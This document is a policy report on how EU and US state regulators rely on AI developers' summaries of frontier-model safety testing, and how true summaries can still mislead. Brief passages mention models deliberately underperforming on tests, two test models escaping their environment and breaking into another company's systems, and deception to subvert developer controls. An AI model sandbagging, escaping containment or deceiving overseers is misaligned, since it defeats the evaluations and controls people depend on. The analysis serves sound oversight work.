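# Regulators' reliance on developers' summary safety reports

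## What a safety summary is and why regulators read summaries

A safety summary is a developer's own condensed account of the risk assessments and tests it has carried out on an AI model. The developer files it with a regulator or publishes it. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. These tests produce far more material than outsiders normally see. Laws in the European Union and in California, New York and Illinois entitle public authorities to a summary of this material, although the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

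### What an evaluation leaves behind

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the term covers a range of methods for assessing large-scale risks at every stage of a model's life. For dangerous abilities, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a four-step procedure. Testers work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and then try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or deals with the risk first.

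Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability with tools, careful prompts, repeated attempts or extra training. A model that fails a task when asked once in plain words may pass it with a search engine and fifty tries. Barnett and Thiergart warn that poor elicitation leads testers to believe a model cannot do something it can. They think testers can guard against this when the concern is human misuse, provided the testers have more access than the public, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. When the concern is a model acting on its own, they do not see how anyone could currently show that the elicitation was good enough, partly because the model might underperform on purpose.

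The developer runs most of these tests itself. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU law requires companies that provide the most advanced models to evaluate them. Outside firms and government institutes also run some tests. When they need non-public access, they usually get it under one-off contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts and that developers can influence what the testers examine and publish.

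An evaluation produces an underlying record: the list of tests run, their settings, the raw outputs, the scores and the internal analyses. In a hypothetical case, a developer writes 150 biology tasks and runs each one ten times in each of four configurations, with and without web search, before and after safety training. This single evaluation of one kind of risk produces 6,000 transcripts, all of which need grading. The public usually sees the result in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests at release, where the whole evaluation may take up a paragraph.

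### Levels of evidence

Between the model and that paragraph lie several stages of condensation. The table follows the invented biology test down through them.

| Evidence | What the reader holds | What the reader loses at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The model itself, with the means to question it and perhaps retrain it | Nothing yet, though the findings depend on the reader's own skill at elicitation. |
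| Raw outputs and logs | The 6,000 transcripts, with settings and scores | The reader can no longer try a test that the developer did not think of, or push the model harder. |
| Full internal report | The analysis that the developer's own staff wrote for its managers | The reader can no longer check whether the graders marked a particular answer correctly. |
| Summary given to the regulator | A few pages of findings | The reader can no longer see which tests, settings and internal doubts the developer left out. |
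| Redacted public version | The same pages with passages removed | The reader loses whatever the developer held back as secret or dangerous, and outside experts lose the chance to correct it. |

In practice, filings do not always separate the last two levels. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, developers summarize their tests on a newly released model in a public transparency report, so the state reads the same summary as the public. Developers send the state a separate confidential summary only for risks from their internal use of their models.

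Some researchers have argued for sending governments much more. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers give them evaluation results along with the underlying code and data, which would put government readers close to the second row of the table. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and two of the co-authors were on its staff, so people inside the industry have also considered the idea.

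### Who reads them

In the EU, the AI Office reads developers' safety summaries. The office is part of the European Commission and, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice send the office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

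Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' confidential summaries about internal use, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's summaries will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Here too, the state's Attorney General will bring any lawsuit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

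The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the state's Emergency Management Agency as the recipient. The agency shares oversight and enforcement with the Attorney General, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of the duties on developers start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

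The state recipients, then, are two emergency-management bodies and a financial supervisor. None of them began as a tester of AI models.

### Degrees of reliance

Reliance means acting on a summary as true, for instance by deciding that a model needs no further inquiry. It has three degrees:

- **Acceptance as filed.** The regulator reads the summary, perhaps checks that it covers the required headings, and asks for nothing more.
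- **Spot checks.** The regulator picks out some of the claims and asks for the records behind them.
- **Full review.** The regulator goes through the whole underlying record.

The degrees differ enormously in the time they take. At five minutes a transcript, one person would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read all 6,000 from the biology test. A random sample of 100 would take about a day. The sample would give a fair idea of whether the graders had marked the answers properly, but it would not reveal a second biology test that the developer had run and never listed. Full review is also limited, because a developer that tested its model half-heartedly will still have a complete and honest record of that test. A regulator needs access to the model to find out at first hand whether the testing was half-hearted.

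The American state laws lean towards letting regulators accept summaries as filed. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports of safety incidents, but not their summaries of risk assessments. The reporting sections of the New York and Illinois acts follow the same pattern. Officials may still read a summary closely, but these laws do not require them to.

The AI Office has more power to look beyond summaries. Its full enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, making its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models mandatory. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained this in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Even so, the European system starts with some trust in developers. CSET notes that regulators will assume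 a developer following the Code complies with the AI Act. The AI Office initially relies on the developer's own reports to learn whether it is following the Code.

### Why regulators work from summaries

The most obvious reason is a shortage of staff. In the same reply, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across two units, one handling regulation and compliance and the other the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts to come during 2027. Filling them all would bring those units to roughly 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose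 models by 2030. The figures of 110 and 160 may not cover quite the same jobs, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters.

The EU AI Office has had some success in recruiting. Alessandro Abate of Oxford is now its lead scientific adviser, a post that was vacant when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared, and Politis adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. In New York, the RAISE Act requires large developers to pay the running costs of the state's new office in proportionate shares. Even with funding, building expertise takes time, and Kolt and colleagues expected governments to need "significant time and talent" before they could make good use of detailed reports.

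Regulators also rely on summaries because there is so much material and it arrives so quickly. The 500 hours in the invented case cover a single evaluation, and a developer runs many before a release. Large developers now release new or substantially changed models within weeks of one another, so a regulator that tried to read everything would still be working through one model when the next appeared. California's officials get no head start, because SB 53 allows a developer to publish its transparency report on the day of release. A slow review loses value because developers constantly adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues observe that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

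Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Test settings and results can reveal how a company trains its models, which is a trade secret. Transcripts of a biology or hacking test may contain the dangerous instructions that the test is meant to keep from spreading, and a government server that stored many of them would be a target for theft. Kolt and colleagues list information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs, ahead of technical competence.

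Secrecy and hazard are much better reasons to give the public a short document than to give the regulator one. SB 53 already exempts the confidential summaries from California's public records law and restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to show unredacted material to an independent auditor, if necessary on the developer's premises and with limits on note-taking. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive records to financial auditors and prospective buyers on controlled terms. Under similar arrangements, a regulator with enough specialists and time could read far more than a summary, so staffing looks like a harder constraint than secrecy or hazard.

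### The author's advantage

The developer that writes a safety summary gains from a favourable reading. A reassured regulator asks fewer questions, and the developer can release its model on time with fewer safeguards to pay for. The developer is also the only party that knows what it left out. Brundage and colleagues find that public information about frontier models rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They want independent auditors to fill the gap. Some of them have a stake in that remedy because they work for organisations that already assess AI models, but their description of what is missing does not depend on the remedy.

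Developers have reasons to be candid. The three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 protects employees in safety roles who report a violation to the authorities. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for years also has a reputation to protect. The effect of these pressures depends on how likely someone is to notice an omission. SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so officials have no template they can use to check for missing tests.

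Suppose that in the biology test the model solved 60 of the 150 tasks when it had web search and had not yet been through safety training, and fewer than ten in each of the other configurations. The developer could truthfully report only the score for the finished model without web search. Another developer that had tested only the finished model without web search could submit an identical page, and an official reading both could not tell which company had seen the higher score.

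## What developers must file, and what stays with them

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the two developers in the biology example could not honestly have submitted the same page. Signatories must report how a model's scores compare across versions and test settings, so the first company would have had to show the 60 tasks its model solved before safety training. California does not list this comparison among the required contents. The laws also differ on deadlines, redaction and whether developers must submit any of the underlying record with the summary.

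### The European Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets the rules for Model Reports. The chapter covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU's term for models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. Commitment 7 governs the Model Report, and Measures 7.1 to 7.5 specify what it must contain.

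Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's architecture, training method and data in general terms, along with the model's abilities and tendencies, how people use it and the versions on offer. The developer also supplies its specification of how the model should behave, including the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

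Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. The justification must include a safety margin that allows for the possibility that poor elicitation made the model look weaker than it is. The developer must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs after release, it must revise the report.

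Developers file most of the evidence under Measure 7.3. The developer must provide all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and for each evaluation it must describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the test was run. It must also compare the model's scores with human baselines where they exist, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It must describe the access and resources that its own testers and any outside evaluators had, which can help an official judge whether a low score followed a serious effort. The same measure covers safeguards and their limitations, security against theft, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

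The word "relevant" is the weak point because the developer decides, at least initially, which results are relevant. If it leaves out an evaluation as irrelevant, the report does not show the omission.

Measure 7.3 also requires the developer to give the regulator a little of the underlying record, in the form of at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the whole biology test counts as one evaluation, the minimum is five transcripts out of 6,000. If the model solved those 60 tasks on all ten attempts, the 600 successes would make up a tenth of the transcripts, and a random draw of five would miss them all 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A sample this small is a poor way to discover a dangerous ability. It is more useful for checking how results were interpreted, because an official can see what a typical task looked like and whether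 the model's answers deserved their marks.

Two further rules partly make up for this. The developer must supply any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it wasn't in the random sample. If the AI Office asks for more random samples, the developer must provide a "sufficiently large number". The developer draws both the original and the additional samples, and Commitment 7 contains no method for proving that a draw was random.

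Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no independent evaluators, it must justify that decision. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a training technique that makes powerful models cheaper to build, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

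#### Deadlines, updates and redactions

Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, so officials are not guaranteed any time to read it before release. The developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, or about three weeks, but only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain only the material required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5. During those three weeks, the public may be using the model while officials have the developer's argument for releasing it but not the test results the argument is based on.

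Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report after release whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or a serious incident has occurred. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market. The developer must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month. The AI Office gets access to each update within five business days after the company approves it.

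The AI Office receives all of this without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the developer require them. Smaller companies may give less detail. The AI Office also gets access to the developer's Framework, under the same rule on redactions, within five business days after the Framework is approved. The Framework is the standing document in which the developer sets out how it assesses risk and which levels of risk it will accept.

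The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2, the developer publishes a summarized version of the Model Report, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards. It may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer must publish this summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and doesn't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

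#### What the developer keeps

Under Measure 10.1, the developer must be ready to give the AI Office, on request, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into larger systems, its safety measures, and its evaluations, including their strategies and results. The developer must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment.

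These are descriptions, and Measure 10.1 does not mention the raw transcripts. Commitment 7 sets no period for keeping them. A developer that expects requests for further samples would be unwise to delete its logs. Still, an official who asks for samples in year three may find a full account of a test but no outputs to check it against.

### What signing the Code changes

The AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 53 requires technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Neither article mentions a Model Report. A developer that signs the Code commits to producing one with the contents and deadlines the Code sets, and gains a recognized way to demonstrate compliance with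 the Act. However, the Code's opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under Article 55(2), a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. This makes the Code something of a yardstick even for companies that rejected it. But a non-signatory has made no promise to deliver five samples per evaluation, or to deliver anything like Measure 7.3 by the day of release. Until officials ask, it may send them far less than a signatory does. (The AI Office's powers to ask are a separate matter from the filing rules.)

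### California's two summaries

Both of California's summaries come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill applies to frontier developers, which train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report on its website before or at the moment it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic contents would fit on a product label: the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, the company's website and a way of contacting it. A large developer adds summaries of four things:

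- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own published safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow the framework for that model

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control. A developer can satisfy the whole requirement in a system card, and most large developers published system cards before the law existed.

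A company could comply with the third item on the list by naming the outside firm and the tests it ran, without saying what the firm found. Under the EU Code, the company would send the AI Office the firm's own report if one was available. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, and no part of the underlying record comes with the transparency report.

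Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, such as using an unreleased model to work on the company's own code. The summary is due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". The statute doesn't list headings for the summary.

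An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the final vote, amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with the confidential summaries. The amendments also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, in which someone other than the developer would have compared the summaries with the record.

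#### Redaction and retention

SB 53's redaction rule covers documents that a developer publishes. The developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

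SB 53's duty to keep records therefore applies only to redacted text. A developer that drafts a paragraph about a worrying test and then redacts it must mark the gap and store the text, but a developer that never writes the paragraph does not have to keep the test results under SB 53. A company that wants to avoid questions is better off summarizing briefly than redacting heavily. The EU Code does not have this loophole, because it requires developers to keep evaluation results whatever they put in the report.

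The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is carrying out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The filing rules rely on that trust, since the filings contain only the developer's summary of the evidence. To verify the claims, an official would have to get the evidence itself some other way.

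### Reports of incidents

Developers also file reports when something goes wrong. These matter for the summaries because an incident can show that an earlier assessment was mistaken.

Signatories of the EU Code send a first report to the AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines apply even if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. Developers send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause and the outputs that led to the incident. The developer keeps the documentation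 for at least five years.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized, aggregated information about these reports once a year.

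In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that California's disclosure rules did not cover it.

The wording of SB 53 shows how that could happen. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model using deception to subvert its own developer's controls, which a break-in at another company need not involve. The transparency report requirement didn't apply either, because giving a model to someone for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it. According to the committee's analysis, one of the concessions to opponents was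 to narrow some incident categories to cases of actual harm. The EU Code's five-day category includes cyberattacks, and its wording looks broad enough to cover such an event.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition is narrow, covering conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Even so, Constantin notes that no other major developer had asked for changes to the law before.

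### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then rewrote it to follow California's SB 53. From January 2027, the state will require much the same published reports and summaries, with similar room for redaction. The main difference is a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Like California's officials, New York's will receive a summary without the underlying record.

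Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, also relies on summaries, but from 2028 an independent auditor with access to unredacted material will check large developers every year. Neither California nor New York yet requires an outside review of the underlying record. Illinois still does not require developers to give that record to the state.

The arrangement spares the state agency from reading and storing the record, but the agency must then trust an auditor's reading of it as well as the developer's.

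### Rules for assessors, and a voluntary accord

California passed two laws on outside assessors in 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check models for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to put both laws into effect faster than planned.

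As described, the two laws regulate assessors and don't change the contents of SB 53's summaries. The laws' practical effect will depend on whether developers have to hire an assessor, and the state's advisers were recommending such a requirement within weeks.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary federal commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a filing with a regulator. An external auditor might well read the underlying record, but the accord imposes no legal consequence on a company that breaks its promise to appoint one.

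### California's November 2026 recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom's office released recommendations that would considerably change California's approach. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the governor, the recommendations contain three main proposals.

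The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also report more kinds of safety incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

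The proposal on standards and testing is the most relevant to safety summaries. SB 53 lets each developer write the framework, run the assessment and summarize the result. Under the recommendations, the state would write the standard and an independent body would run the assessment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, adds that licensed verification organizations would need sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their findings unredacted. Regulators would still read a summary of tests they did not run, but the company that wants to release the model would no longer write it.

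It then matters who picks the author. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or skill. They also want it to consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire their own evaluators. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep getting work.

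Other proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could track that figure from one filing to the next, which is hard to do with a prose summary of risk.

The recommendations need legislation to become law, and lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Wiblin, who advocates the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, is optimistic about its chances because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. SB 53 also passed with wide support, but only after its audit requirements were removed.

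### The regimes compared

The table covers the summaries and leaves out incident reports.

| Regime | What the developer files | When | With whom | What it may redact | Underlying record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | Justification for release, all relevant evaluation results, methods, safeguards, available outside reports | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; updates at least every six months for top models, with exceptions | AI Office | Only what national security laws require | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request |
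| EU Code, public version | High-level results and safeguards | No fixed date | The public | Sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards | None |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments, results and third-party involvement | Before or at release | The public | Trade secrets, security and safety matters, with reasons; developer keeps the full text for five years | None |
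| California SB 53, internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | No specific rule | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Reports and summaries close to California's | From 1 January 2027 | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California | None |
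| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries, with an annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency | The auditor sees unredacted material | Open to the auditor |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No filing among the reported terms | Signed 29 September 2026 | No regulator | Does not arise | Stays with the company and any auditor it appoints |
| California's November 2026 proposals (not law) | Independent verifiers report their findings | Throughout training, development and deployment | State regulators | Nothing in the verifiers' findings | Verifiers get access to the model |

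## How an accurate summary can mislead

Under every law described so far, the developer summarizes its own test results. It decides which tests to mention and which version of the model the figures describe. It also decides how hard to push the model, how many tries to allow and whether to leave the safeguards on. It then averages the results and draws a conclusion about risk. Any of these decisions can change what an official believes without making any statement in the summary false. Lawyers call a true but misleading statement a half-truth.

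### Which tests, and which model

A developer can run two tests and describe only one in its summary. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, compared the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published with the conclusions they drew. Stein-Perlman noted that DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of questions. The only results DeepMind shared on biological threats came from six multiple-choice tests. Because DeepMind mentioned the red-teaming, an official would at least know to ask about it.

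Developers can also keep using a test but drop a warning about it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described a biology test called LAB-Bench as saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the test to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman points out that in its report on Claude 4, Anthropic did not repeat the warning and simply wrote that its models were below the threshold. Anthropic may have had a good reason to change its mind, but it didn't give one. An official who read only the later report would have given weight to a result that the company had recently discounted.

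Many model releases come with no published safety result. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. It did not count general claims that a company had evaluated a model, which can be true but uninformative. The companies may have tested more models in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

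A reported score may come from a slightly different product. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra computing power. As quoted by the blog 4o4-ai, OpenAI's system card treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version, with separate tests where the extra computing power could materially affect the risk. This avoids a lot of duplicate testing, but the reader has to trust OpenAI's judgment about which GPT-5.5 results also apply to Pro.

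The gap is wider for AI agents, which combine a model with tools that let it act on its own. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of 30 leading agents had formal safety documents about the agent itself.

A product can also change after the test. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30 per cent during the three months the researchers spent finishing their study. Google had added a filter to the interface that customers' software uses to reach the model. A summary based on the earlier measurements would have made the product look more dangerous than it now was.

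### Effort and attempts

Outsiders find elicitation especially hard to judge, because a low score looks the same whether or not the testers tried hard. The clearest evidence comes from someone else repeating the test. Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests in which Meta's elicitation was very poor. When other researchers redid them, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. In his view, the model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta had been wrong to use those results to rule out danger.

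Stein-Perlman gives another example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21. METR had previously obtained a score of 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference. Stein-Perlman also admits that he cherry-picked his examples, because outsiders lack the information for a systematic analysis. The examples are good evidence of how large the error can be, but not of how often it occurs.

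Developers know that test scores can understate what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in the real world. If a summary gives only the score, an official who reads that a model solved 15 per cent of the tasks will probably take the figure as an estimate of the model's ability, although the testers regard it as a minimum.

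Listing the test settings only partly solves this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, checks whether each paper discloses settings such as tool use, reasoning mode and prompting strategy. It acknowledges that prompt quality also affects a model's score, and that a paper can pass every disclosure check while using bad prompts.

#### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task on 20 per cent of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten of ten attempts fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 89 per cent. That chance is 49 per cent with three attempts and 99 per cent with twenty.

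The 20 per cent and 89 per cent figures are both accurate. The lower figure applies to a customer who asks once and gives up. Someone trying to break into a network can keep asking for hours, so a summary that gives only the lower figure misleads an official worried about persistent attackers.

The official can't safely do the conversion alone, because attempts are often not independent. If a model averages 20 per cent on a test of 100 tasks, it might solve each task one time in five, in which case ten attempts at every task would raise the score to about 89 per cent. Or it might solve the same 20 tasks every time, and the score would stay at 20 per cent. If it solved half the tasks 40 per cent of the time and the other half never, the score would rise to about 50 per cent. To tell these cases apart, the official needs the results for each task over repeated runs.

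It also matters whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows at once, but someone with ten candidate recipes for a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find the one that works.

Real scores have changed about as much as the invented one. DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. Stein-Perlman reports that the score was about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it with several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that if a model succeeds a tenth of the time, developers could probably improve it without much trouble. Anthropic later reported results from single attempts.

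### Safeguards on or off

A model may fail to give dangerous instructions because it lacks the knowledge or because its safety training makes it refuse. The difference matters if someone finds a prompt that gets around the refusals, or steals the model and trains them away. Testers can turn the safeguards off to measure the model's knowledge, or leave them on to measure how well the safeguards work.

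*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards, and found that most reported only one. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. For Claude 3.5, Anthropic reported the abilities of "low-refusal" versions without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google gave only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta's published account of its chemical, biological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 amounted to one sentence saying it had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors. These models are now old, and the companies' practices may have changed.

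The researchers, who work at the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the idea on four models. They first measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to set off the safety filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
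|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A summary with only the middle column would make GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky. A summary with only the last column would make o1 look similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 would give a thief who removed the safeguards much more chemistry knowledge. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used knowledge scores as a stand-in, and they present the exercise as an illustration rather than a formal safety evaluation.

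OpenAI now tests for safety and for dangerous abilities at different reasoning settings. According to its August update on GPT-5.6, it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting available to customers, because that covers the vast majority of use. It measures dangerous abilities at the highest setting to get an upper bound. Both choices are sensible, and OpenAI discloses them. But if a shorter summary put the two scores side by side without the settings, an official would naturally assume the tests were run under the same conditions, and wouldn't think to ask how well the model refuses at the highest setting.

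### Averages and question formats

An accurate average can hide a serious weakness in one category. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 harmful requests, 100 in each of ten categories, and the model refuses 99 per cent of them. If the ten failures are spread evenly, the model refuses 99 per cent in every category, but if all ten concern biological weapons, it refuses only 90 per cent of those requests. Its refusals in the other nine categories would not hinder an attacker seeking help with biological weapons.

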